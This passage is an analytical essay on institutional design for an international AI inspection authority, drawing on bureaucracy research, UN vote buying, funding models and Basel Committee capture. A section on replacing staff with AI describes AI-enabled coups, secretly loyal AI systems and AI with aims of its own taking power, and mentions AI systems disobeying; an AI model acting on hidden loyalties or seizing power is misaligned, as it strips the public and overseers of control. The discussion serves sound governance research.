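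An auditor would find no waste here, because the agency carries out every inspection as cheaply as possible. If the cost per inspection fell to $40,000, the agency would stop at 50 inspections, since more would be worth nothing to the sponsor. Its budget would be $2.5 million and its true costs $2 million, leaving $500,000 that Niskanen called "fat". He expected such an agency to have no interest in finding out its minimum costs.

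Niskanen suggested making agencies compete, hiring private firms to do the work, or paying senior officials more when they deliver the same output on a smaller budget. A single world authority rules out competition. Paying officials to save money would be risky, because nobody can count the catastrophes an inspectorate has prevented, and the easiest way to save is to inspect less thoroughly.

### Sponsors who bargain and officials who want other things

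Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally because it tells the agency the most it would pay for each amount of work and then lets the agency choose the amount. Miller and Moe modelled a committee that pays a fixed price per unit and picks the quantity itself.

If the committee keeps its valuation secret and asks how much the agency would supply at each price, an agency that wants a big budget offers as much as that price can cover. This reveals its true costs. If the committee reveals its valuation first, the agency can quote a false price. Applied to the inspections above, the models give these numbers:

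| | Cost of $60,000 each | Cost of $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient number | 20 | 30 |
| Niskanen's all-or-nothing offer | 40 | 50 |
| Committee reveals its valuation first | 20 | 25 |
| Committee hides its valuation | 20 | 30 |

When each inspection costs $40,000, an agency that knows the committee's valuation will claim it costs $50,000. This gets the agency the largest budget available, but the committee buys only 25 inspections. Like Niskanen's agency, this one seeks the largest budget it can get, but it provides too few inspections. *A Critical Comment on Niskanen's Model* (Casas-Pardo and Puchades-Navarro, 2001) also treats the agency and the politicians as a single seller facing a single buyer, and concludes that this relationship does not itself cause oversupply.

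The Executive Council in the MIRI draft adopts the budget, so it could bargain by hiding how much it values inspections. But it would have trouble hiding this after its members had signed a treaty to prevent human extinction.

Other critics doubted that officials care most about the budget. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, recounts that the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger persuaded Niskanen to revise his model in 1975. In the new version, officials value the gap between the budget and the true cost of the work. A private manager can take part of that gap as income, but civil service rules forbid this, so an official uses it to make the job easier, for instance by not making sure everyone works hard. An AI authority with this problem might have a large staff but carry out few inspections, which is more dangerous than carrying out too many.

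The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials prefer interesting policy work close to ministers, and are willing to give up budgets and routine tasks to get it. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested this in interviews with 77 retired and serving British civil servants. From 1988 their departments had moved routine work into separate agencies, as one would expect from Dunleavy's theory. But Marsh and his colleagues concluded that politicians were mainly responsible for the change, that some officials liked management, and that senior officials ended up doing more of it. The officials may have described their own motives generously, but the interviews suggest that they did not all share a single motive.

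The wider evidence for budget maximizing is mixed. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) presented what it called the first direct tests of Niskanen's predictions and found no support for them. Government Executive (2002) reported a survey by Dolan in which senior American officials wanted to spend less than the public did on 13 of 15 programmes. Health officials wanted to spend less than the public did even on health care, which their own department handled.

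According to Weimer, Niskanen later accepted that some officials are zealots for their agency's work. An AI authority would probably attract many of them. An inspector who believes one hidden cluster of chips could kill everyone will ask for more inspections whether or not they bring a promotion, so a growing budget wouldn't by itself show that officials were acting selfishly.

### Staff growth in international organizations

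The economist Roland Vaubel applied this kind of reasoning to international organizations. Voters control their governments only imperfectly, and governments have the same trouble controlling the organizations they join, so the officials who work there have a good deal of freedom. Vaubel expected the problem to worsen as more countries join, because each government then pays a smaller share of the bill and gains less by watching how the staff spend it. A government that does find waste also has to persuade more partners to act.

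Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007), in *Staff growth in international organizations*, looked for signs that officials serve themselves, using 817 annual observations of 27 bodies between 1950 and 2001. They excluded three bodies from the main analysis because their membership never grew or grew only late in the period. In the other 24, staff grew by an average of 3.2% a year and membership by 2.5%. Civilian government employment in 18 rich countries grew by 2.1% a year over a similar period.

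An organization may also hire people because it has more to do. Vaubel and his colleagues therefore controlled for changes in each body's tasks, using measures such as the number of loan agreements at the International Monetary Fund. After this adjustment, a 10% increase in members was associated with an increase of about 14% in staff.

That result is fragile. Staff and membership both rose for decades, so they would look related even if neither affected the other. In a version of the analysis that allowed for a general trend over time, 10% more members went with only about 10% more staff, and most other versions gave a smaller figure. Even the original result wouldn't prove that officials were serving themselves, because coordinating a larger organization takes proportionally more people.

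The organizations' average staff growth also fell, from 4.6% a year before 1985 to 1.2% afterwards, and the Food and Agriculture Organization shrank from 6,951 people to 4,072 by 1999. Vaubel and colleagues attributed most of the slowdown to American pressure, which began under President Reagan. They found that staffs were smaller when the United States paid a large share of the costs and had a Republican president, and concluded that there is no "iron law" of bureaucratic growth.

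The record of the IAEA, the closest existing parallel to an AI inspectorate, supports them. Its staff tripled from 661 in 1964 to 1,964 in 1985, but then rose only to 2,136 by 2000, even though the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had given the agency more to look for. Governments can evidently limit the size of an inspectorate's staff. An AI authority might end up with too few inspectors, as Olson's argument would predict.

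The MIRI Council would begin with two governments, each paying enough to have a strong reason to watch the staff. If Vaubel is right, that reason would weaken as more countries joined. Governments can also tighten their oversight once they notice a problem. Heldt et al. (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack*, note that states did so partly because they thought some international bureaucracies had overstepped their mandates.

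### Michels on the German Social Democrats

An organization's leaders can become too powerful to remove even if they never enlarge its budget. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that this happens in every large organization, and called it the iron law of oligarchy. He drew mainly on Germany's Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged. The party made a good test because it preached equality and its members chose their leaders.

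Michels started from the party's size. Its hundreds of thousands of members couldn't meet to discuss every decision, so they elected delegates and hired full-time officials. These officials learned to draft laws, run newspapers and negotiate, while most members had jobs elsewhere and little time to learn. The officials also came to control the party's money, press and meeting agendas. A challenger had to win over members who heard about party affairs mostly from the leaders' newspapers. Many members were also grateful to their leaders, or uninterested, and didn't attend meetings.

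Holding office then changed what the leaders wanted. A factory worker who became an editor or a member of parliament would lose income and status by going back. Such leaders avoided risks that might get the party banned, and they gradually came to treat its survival as more important than the revolution it was supposed to bring about.

In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund Germany's war after years of denouncing militarism. The vote seemed to confirm Michels's view, but many ordinary members also supported the war, so it doesn't prove that the leaders had betrayed them. Long tenure is ambiguous evidence too, because satisfied members may re-elect a leader they could easily have removed.

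### Printers and wikis

The most famous exception is an American printers' union, the International Typographical Union. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organized parties had competed for the union's leadership for decades, and sitting officers regularly lost elections.

Lipset and his co-authors attributed this to the printers' unusual circumstances. Printers earned nearly as much as their union's officers, so a defeated officer could return to the trade without much hardship. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs that the leadership didn't run. Local branches were older than the national union and stayed independent of it, which gave opponents somewhere to build support. Few organizations have all these advantages, and the three sociologists ended up almost as pessimistic as Michels.

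A study of one union can show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested Michels's law on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together. All were among the largest on Wikia, a commercial host, and the data covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010. If Michels was right, the volunteers with formal authority as administrators should have tightened their control as their wikis grew.

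On average, when the number of registered contributors was about 2.7 times as large, the odds of appointing a new administrator were 19% lower. A 1% increase in registered contributors was associated with 3% more administrative edits by administrators, out of the same total, and with 5% more cases in which administrators deleted experienced contributors' work.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. If administrators' edits rose 3% for every 1% that a wiki grew, they would increase eightfold when the wiki doubled in size, which is impossible if administrators already made more than an eighth of the fixed total. Deletions also may not show selfishness, since an administrator may have been removing bad writing. Shaw and Hill add that some wikis looked more democratic than others, and they couldn't explain why. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced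 software communities* (2022) says it is still unclear whether open-source software projects follow the same pattern.

Michels's law therefore looks more like a strong tendency than a law. It seems to weaken where an organized opposition has its own money and means of communication, and where losing office would not hurt leaders much. It can also be reversed. The sociologists Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman studied American union branches that revived after years of stagnation, and found that a crisis, newcomers from other movements and pressure from the national union helped break the old habits.

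### Operators with exclusive information and force

The MIRI authority would give its staff several of the advantages that Michels described. They would hold the inventory of the world's chips and know how close each developer was to the limits. Even if the Council could easily dismiss a Director-General, the new one would depend on the staff for months. Their pay might also make leaving costly. Vaubel and his colleagues cite evidence that after-tax salaries at several international organizations were at least 50% higher than those of comparable national officials.

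The staff's interests could also diverge from the treaty's purpose. If researchers claimed to have found a way to make superintelligence safe, governments would ask the Technical Body to judge the claim, and its experts would lose their jobs if they accepted it. They might be right to remain sceptical, but outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from self-interest.

However, the people above these experts would be much better informed than a German factory worker in 1911. The United States and China have their own spies and AI engineers, and each would have a reason to expose officials who favoured the other. A smaller member state couldn't check the staff's work so easily. The Council could increase the number of people who understand the system by rotating specialists through the authority and back to their governments.

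The draft leaves force with governments, which removes the worst possibility. A true world enforcement authority would have its own means of coercion. Zupan's example of what an armed staff can do with them is the Janissaries, an elite Ottoman infantry corps that grew from 20,000 in 1575 to 135,000 in 1823. They made their positions hereditary, resisted attempts to cut their privileges and murdered two sultans who favoured reform. In 1826 another sultan abolished the corps and had more than 6,000 of its members executed in a single night.

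### Replacing the staff with AI

An authority's leaders need subordinates who will carry out their orders, and human subordinates can refuse. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models officials who care about policy and serve a president who imposes decisions on them. Some work less hard, and others resign to avoid taking part in policies they dislike. In the model, certain moderates are the most likely to quit, while officials with more extreme views may stay in the hope of shaping policy under a later president. Refusal therefore checks leaders unevenly, and it can leave an agency with fewer moderates.

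AI systems might remove this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They identify three dangers:

- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

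The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants. A Director-General with obedient AI inspectors wouldn't have to persuade anyone to overlook a friend's violation or make up one by an enemy, and no inspector would resign or talk to a journalist.

This argument is about AI systems more capable than today's, and not everyone accepts that they would make a leader secure. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that people who seize power this way would have to trust their AI, because they couldn't easily use humans to control it as well. Systems with aims of their own might then take power. That risk might deter a careful leader, but it shouldn't reassure the public, since the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI systems can disobey without protecting anyone.

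AI staff might also reduce the problems that Niskanen and Michels described. Software has no pension to protect and can't later take a job with a company it inspects. Human staff sometimes refuse orders for selfish reasons, as in the cases of the two murdered sultans. Developers could train AI inspectors to reject unlawful orders, and a leader couldn't get around a refusal by trying another copy of the same model. But whoever controlled the training could remove that safeguard from every copy at once.

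Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against misuse, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The MIRI authority would have difficulty with the last of these, because it would probably have to get its best models from the companies it regulated. The Council could instead require both founding governments to approve any change to the inspectors' instructions, and let only human officers decide whether to disable a company's chips. It would then have to pay and supervise those officers, who could still refuse an order for selfish reasons.

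## Statistical studies of money and votes in international organizations

The governments that supervise an authority's staff can also put their own interests first, for instance by trading their votes for money. They rarely write such bargains down, so researchers look for evidence of them in public records of aid and loans. Most of these studies concern the UN Security Council, where countries gain and lose votes on a fixed schedule.

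### What a two-year seat is worth

Besides the five permanent members with vetoes, the Council has ten temporary ones, who serve for two years and can't run again immediately. A resolution needs nine votes. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, asked whether developing countries get more aid while they hold a temporary seat. Regional powers such as Brazil win seats more often than small countries do, and they may attract more aid anyway, so the two economists compared each country with itself at other times. In simplified form, their equation is

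ln(aid) = b × member + country effect + year effect + other factors

"Member" equals 1 while the country is on the Council and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes changes in aid common to all countries.

For American aid from 1946 to 2001, b was 0.466, an increase of 59%. For aid from UN agencies, b was 0.075, or 8%. These averages are quite uncertain. The American figure is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 150%. The UN figure is not statistically different from zero.

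The timing of the aid is more convincing evidence. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the quietest third, temporary members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, they got nearly 170% more from the United States and 53% more from the UN. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a war. American aid also rose in the year a country won its election, peaked in the second year of its term, and then fell back close to its old level. Donors responding only to a country's poverty would have had no reason to withdraw the extra aid when it left the Council.

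The typical developing country on the Council could expect an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in an important year. The increase in UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, which had always had an American director. But donors earmark some of UNICEF's money for particular projects, so the United States may have been directing its own donations rather than other countries' money.

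Money may also help a country win a seat on the Security Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states giving more foreign aid are more likely to be elected.

### Paying through the IMF and the World Bank

*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) studied 197 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to have a loan programme with the International Monetary Fund. It also found some evidence that the Fund set fewer conditions for these countries. The United States can't approve a loan alone, but together with Japan, Germany, France and Britain it held nearly 40% of the Fund's votes.

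A government that wants a favour has several reasons to pay through the Fund. Its own voters are less likely to notice, and other members share the cost. The Fund also pays in instalments, so it can stop paying if the borrower misbehaves. Dreher and his co-authors cite a journalist's account of Zimbabwe in the early 1990s. After Zimbabwe failed to support one resolution on Iraq, the Fund reportedly threatened it with new loan conditions, and Zimbabwe then supported eleven resolutions against Iraq.

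The results for the World Bank are similar but less consistent. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that UN Security Council members received more projects, but that membership didn't affect the size of their loans.

### From seats to votes

Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, objected that aid to Council members isn't necessarily payment for their votes, since donors might be rewarding a country's new prominence and most Council votes are unanimous.

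In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) answered part of this objection by collecting 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 Council decisions. They separated temporary members that always voted with the United States in a given year from those that disagreed at least once. The table shows how much more each group received than countries outside the Council.

| | Always voted with the United States | Disagreed at least once |
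|---|---|---|
| American aid | +42% | +1% |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically significant. The gap between the two groups is significant for American aid and IMF loans but not for World Bank loans.

They also found that the United States tended to reward friendly governments directly and less friendly ones through the two lenders, where Congress and voters would be less likely to object. American aid to Bangladesh fell in 1979, but new IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next. Bangladesh voted for a resolution telling Iran to release its American hostages, but the whole Council supported it, so the loans probably didn't decide Bangladesh's vote.

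A US president can benefit from paying for Council votes that aren't needed to pass a resolution. Dreher, Lang and their co-authors cite evidence that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

It is still difficult to show that governments trade votes for aid. A government that is growing friendlier to the United States may vote with it and receive more aid without any bargain, and nobody can observe how that government would have voted without the money. The results held when the researchers controlled for how often a country had agreed with the United States in the General Assembly the year before, but they acknowledge that other hidden causes could remain.

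### Whales

The International Whaling Commission offers a cleaner test, because nearly all its votes concern the same question. In 1982 it voted to suspend commercial whaling, and ending the suspension would take a two-thirds majority. Japan wanted to end it, but the United States, Britain and France consistently opposed Japan. Any country could join for a modest fee, and each had one vote. Mongolia and Mali, which are landlocked, joined and voted with Japan.

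Dippel found that when a poorer country joined Japan's bloc, Japanese aid to it rose by about $9 per inhabitant after one year and $18 after two, and stayed at that level. Aid from the three opponents fell by about $19. If the country had simply been becoming more open to the world, aid should have risen from everyone.

Japan increased its aid to a country only after that country changed sides, as one would expect if the aid were a reward. Aid from Japan's opponents had begun falling before the change, so some countries may have turned to Japan because they were losing money elsewhere. It is unclear how much of the later fall was punishment.

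When every country has an equal vote, small countries' votes cost less to buy. In Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, $18 per person comes to roughly $1.3 million a year, whereas in India it would have come to about $20 billion. Dominica and other Caribbean islands contributed most to Dippel's result for Japan.

Japan denied buying votes. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), Japan's alternate commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, pointed out that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. This comparison is a poor defence because India had nearly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about 50 times as much aid per person. That difference doesn't prove that Japan bought St Vincent's vote, since small countries usually get more aid per head.

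Some officials were evidently willing to sell their votes. Associated Press' *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010) describes how reporters from a London newspaper posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted votes against whaling. They secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating over bribes.

Japan itself proposed secret ballots every year from 2001 to 2006, even though they would prevent a vote buyer from checking what it had paid for. Dippel suggests that secrecy could have protected friendly governments from their own citizens, many of whom had little sympathy for whaling, and so reduced the price of their votes. Japan's bloc never came close to a two-thirds majority. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

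If the MIRI Council admitted small members, the veto would make them attractive targets for vote buying. Someone who wanted to stop the Council from tightening a limit would need to buy only one member's vote, and could choose the cheapest.

Governments could also trade the authority's favours for influence elsewhere. The Security Council studies suggest that governments used the IMF and UNICEF to buy influence in the Council. A powerful state might similarly get the AI authority to approve a training permit for another country's company in return for that country's vote on trade or war. FIFA's development grants to its voting members are a simpler example of favours that can be traded for votes.

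### Four ways to pay for an authority

A government that funds the authority directly may not need to buy votes. *Assessed dues* follow an agreed scale, as they would in the MIRI draft, while *earmarked* contributions are voluntary and restricted to a purpose the donor chooses. An authority could also be funded by fees from the companies it regulates or by income from an endowment.

| Source of money | Who gains leverage | How they can use it |
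|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | Governments with the largest shares | Pay late or leave |
| Earmarked gifts | Donors, including private ones | Choose which work gets done |
| Fees from regulated companies | The industry as a whole | Bargain over the terms when fees come up for renewal |
| Endowment | The founding donors, then whoever manages the fund | Set the original conditions, then spend with little supervision |

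The endowment protects best against threats to cut off money. It is also expensive, since an authority that spent $400 million a year and withdrew 4% of its fund annually would need $10 billion at the start. And if Michels was right about how leaders entrench themselves, leaders who didn't have to ask anyone for money would be harder to remove.

### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) has relied heavily on earmarked money. By 2020–21, assessed dues covered only about 16% of its budget. The Gates Foundation, which has no vote at the WHO's assembly, became one of its largest funders and gave much of its money to fight polio. Eradicating polio is an excellent cause, but a health ministry that wanted the WHO to spend more on mental illness could not redirect that money by voting.

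In 2022 the member states agreed to raise dues gradually to half of the 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% increase for 2024–25 and another 20% for 2026–27.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country had given about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, roughly a sixth of the WHO's funding, and most of it was voluntary. It left about $260 million in dues unpaid. The WHO had proposed a core budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but in May 2025 its members approved only $4.2 billion, 21% less. The organization planned to shrink its staff by nearly a quarter by mid-2026.

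Higher dues would not have prevented this. The American share of the dues was 22%, so a WHO funded entirely by dues would have lost more than a sixth of its income. Dues stop donors from choosing individual projects, but they leave the organization dependent on its largest member. In 1985 Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed lowering the maximum share of the UN's budget that any one country paid, so that the UN would depend less on a single member. A lower maximum would help an AI authority too, if other governments were willing to pay more.

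A government can also use its departure as leverage only once. When the United States left the WHO, it gave up its vote along with its dues, and other donors gained influence. A country with most of the world's AI chips would have more power over an AI authority, because its departure would remove much of what the authority was meant to inspect.

### Drug companies and their regulator

American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, when patients and manufacturers were complaining about slow approvals. Companies now pay more than $4 million for most new drug applications, and fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of reviewing medicines. A company pays the same amount whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval.

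The industry has leverage because the law authorizing the fees expires every five years. For each renewal, the FDA negotiates with companies over what it will deliver in return for the next five years of fees, including deadlines for decisions. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. This suggests that reviewers rushed. FDA officials disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 study.

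Faster approval also saves lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the first two fee agreements had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years of life. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the public may have gained from an arrangement the industry wanted.

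The effect of the fees is hard to separate from that of the deadlines, which Congress could have imposed while paying for reviews through taxes. An AI authority that charged for permits should at least keep the companies out of negotiations over its deadlines. A danger it missed could do far more harm than a drug the FDA has to withdraw, and delaying a model's training by a week would rarely cause any deaths.

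### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects stocks and factories under a 1993 treaty. Its members unanimously reappointed him in 2000. He was trying to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have opened the country to his inspectors, while the Bush administration was considering an invasion.

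The United States, which was responsible for 22% of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accused the director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and demanded that he resign. The organization was already short of money, and American pressure made members fear that it would lose its largest contributor if he stayed. After failing to win a vote in the executive council, the United States called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the governments that took part voted for it.

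Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003, after the invasion of Iraq and after he had been replaced, the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It found the reasons for the dismissal vague, and held that officials like Bustani couldn't be independent if governments that lost confidence in them were free to dismiss them. It awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

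The MIRI draft would make such a removal easier, because the Council could dismiss the Director-General at any time. A tribunal might then find the removal lawful.

### When funders are right to complain

Governments that pay for an authority have good reason to ask how it spends their money, but a much weaker claim to choose which factories it inspects. The American pressure that Vaubel described was perhaps justified, since some international organizations may well have been overstaffed. Bustani's critics could also have been right about his management. Funders can make such complaints without steering decisions if they put the charges in writing, let the official answer, and leave the judgement to someone who doesn't depend on their money.

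Dependence on governments doesn't always ruin an agency's work. *The costs of favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, 2010) examined ratings of more than 8,000 World Bank projects. Projects for Security Council members were no more likely than others to get a poor rating, except in countries already financially vulnerable, for example from high short-term debt. Politics may have affected which countries got projects without much affecting how well the staff carried them out. The staff wrote many of the ratings themselves, but the Bank's independent evaluators audited about a third of the projects and found the same share satisfactory, 73%.

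Carpenter studied a different kind of independence in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of three American departments between 1862 and 1928. All three depended on Congress for money. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won considerable freedom because their reputations for competence and support from many different groups made them politically risky to overrule. The Interior Department had neither and won much less. Three departments are too few to establish a general law, and an agency that relies on the support of the groups it serves may end up putting their interests first.

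Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, survived pressure much like that on Bustani. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, tried to deny him a third term after he publicly contradicted its claims about Iraq. But other governments supported him, no rival came forward, and he had turned out to be largely right about Iraq. The United States dropped its opposition, and the board reappointed him in 2005. An AI authority that had to keep most of its findings secret would have fewer chances to earn public trust by being proved right.

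## Case studies of the Basel Committee, Codex Alimentarius and ICANN

A government may also take a company's side in an international body without receiving anything for its vote, because it regards the company's success as its own. The best evidence comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets safety standards for banks. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets similar standards for food, and ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), a California nonprofit, manages the internet's domain names. All three make rules that reach most of the world, and some companies could gain a lot from the details.

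### How the Basel Committee makes a rule

After a German and an American bank collapsed in 1974, the central banks of the Group of Ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee to stop such failures from spreading across borders. Its members are now central banks and bank regulators from 28 countries and other jurisdictions. Developing countries had no seats until about 2009.

The Basel Committee's best-known rules concern *capital*, the part of a bank's funding, mostly from shareholders, that can absorb losses. A bank that has lent $100 million and holds $8 million of capital can lose $8 million before its depositors are in danger. Bankers usually want to hold less, because the same shareholders' money can then support more lending and earn a higher return.

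A new rule usually starts with a request from the G20 governments. A working group of national regulators drafts a proposal, and the Basel Committee publishes it and gives banks and the public three months to comment. The regulators then negotiate the final text in private and must all agree to it. The Committee has never held a vote. Under its charter, members are expected to promote global financial stability and not solely national interests.

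The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until governments write them into national law. More than 100 countries did so with the second set, Basel II, though most of them had no part in drafting it. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) gives the example of Iran, whose central bank governor adopted international standards to reassure foreign lenders that Iranian banks were safe to deal with.

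### Two accounts of Basel II

The first Basel accord, in 1988, used a simple formula:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Ordinary corporate loans had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for every $100 million lent. The weights were crude, since a loan to a secure, famous company counted the same as a customer's overdraft. Banks exploited this by choosing the riskiest loans in each category. In 1999 the Committee proposed a replacement meant to keep total capital at least as high, treat banks fairly and cover more kinds of risk.

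*Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall, 2009) argues that large international banks captured the Basel II process and that the final 2004 accord missed all three of its aims. The banks' main lobby, the Institute of International Finance, began pressing in 1997 for permission to calculate risk with the banks' own models. Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles" to this in 1998, and the Committee's 1999 draft gave the idea only a few paragraphs, but the 2001 draft contained a fully worked-out method. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the Committee, had co-founded the institute, and its working groups helped the Committee's subcommittees draft parts of the accord.

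Small banks and developing countries mostly objected after the 2001 draft, when the Committee was unwilling to discard years of work. A vice president of an American community bank association told Lall, "We didn't get involved until quite a late stage". Lall concludes that large banks won because they arrived first, and that money alone would not have been enough. He expects early arrival to matter most where negotiators don't need a parliament to ratify the result. In *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, Lall (2014) adds that informal social ties to officials help determine who arrives first.

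In the Committee's own 2006 study, banks that used the advanced models could expect their capital requirements to fall by 7% to 27%, while those on the standard method faced an increase of 1.7%. Requirements for the safest-rated securities built from bundles of loans fell even more. The 1999 draft gave these securities a risk weight of 20%, so a bank holding $1 billion of them would have needed $16 million of capital. The final weight for banks with advanced models was as low as 7%, which required $5.6 million. Many such securities lost heavily in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

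Lall blames Basel II for part of that crisis. The accord had barely taken effect, but he points out that banks started preparing for it in 2004. In July 2007, Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, said it was raising its dividend because its Basel II review had left it with surplus capital. It failed soon afterwards. But low interest rates and rising house prices also encouraged reckless lending, and Lall's evidence can't separate their effects from those of the accord.

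Young's *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012) used archives and interviews with participants to study the same negotiations and reached a less sweeping conclusion. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee but often failed to turn it into influence, and the influence they did have sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. Disagreement among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, and no single condition guaranteed success.

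The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lall studied four issues on which the industry got most of what it wanted, while Young studied a wider range of campaigns, including failures. A lobby could lose most of its campaigns and still do very well by winning on internal models, which affected the capital required for most of a large bank's lending.

Lall's prediction about Basel III, which the Committee drew up after the crisis, was too pessimistic. Commain (2022) compared the first proposals with the final rules on 29 issues and found concessions to banks, but also strict rules that banks had strongly opposed.

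### The leaked positions

The Basel Committee doesn't publish its minutes, so for years outsiders couldn't check which regulators had defended which banks. But Risk.net, a trade publication, reported individual regulators' positions, probably because someone in the working groups was leaking them. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses these reports, parliamentary records and other news to reconstruct 172 positions on 30 issues from Basel II and Basel III. The regulators came from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, with the European Union added for Basel III.

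They compared each position with the public comments of the largest bank in the same country, which they call its national champion.

| The national champion | Regulator opposed the rule | Regulator did not | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed it more than foreign champions did | 28 | 8 | 78% |
| Opposed it about as much as foreign champions did | 8 | 75 | 10% |
| Did not oppose it | 0 | 53 | 0% |

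Regulators never opposed a rule that their champion accepted. But they also went along with 83 of the 119 rules that it disliked, so capture was far from complete. They mostly took its side when a rule threatened to hurt it more than its foreign rivals.

Haselmann and colleagues also scored each bank's position on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. After they controlled for lasting differences between countries and between issues, each step a champion took towards opposition raised the chance that the regulator would also oppose the rule by 30 percentage points. The increase was 45 points on issues that divided the champions, but small and not statistically significant on issues where they agreed. Smaller banks' positions had no detectable effect once the analysis included the champion's position.

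These figures depend on incomplete records. When the researchers found no report of a regulator's position, they counted the regulator as not opposed, reasoning that opposition is easier to find. But some regulators may have objected without any journalist hearing about it. If reporters were more likely to learn of a regulator's objection when its banks were also complaining loudly, the link would look stronger than it was.

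A country's banks and regulators might also have disliked the same rules for unrelated reasons. To test this, the researchers looked at whether regulators changed their tone after banks took a position. They collected speeches that regulators gave between 2009 and 2016 (about 2,000 according to the paper's introduction, but about 1,500 according to its data section) and analysed 1,439 of them. Software sorted the sentences by topic, and the researchers counted positive and negative words in those about regulation.

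In the six months after the Committee published a proposal that a national champion opposed, speeches by that country's regulators were about six percentage points less likely to favour regulation. Their tone on other economic subjects barely changed. Andreas Dombret, a German central banker, reversed his position unusually clearly. In October 2015 he called an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital, "a reasonable approach". In November 2016 he said one of Germany's main aims in the negotiations was to avoid introducing one.

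### Capture or national interest?

A regulator might support a national champion because the failure of such a large bank would damage the whole country. Haselmann and colleagues reasoned that a regulator with this motive should pay less attention to the champion where small banks hold more of the market. They found no such difference, and on disputed issues regulators in those countries followed the champion at least as closely as regulators elsewhere did. This test isn't decisive, because one very large bank can endanger a financial system even if small banks together have more customers. *The Power of Delay* (2021) argues that governments whose economies depend on bank lending have to protect their banks whether or not anyone lobbies them.

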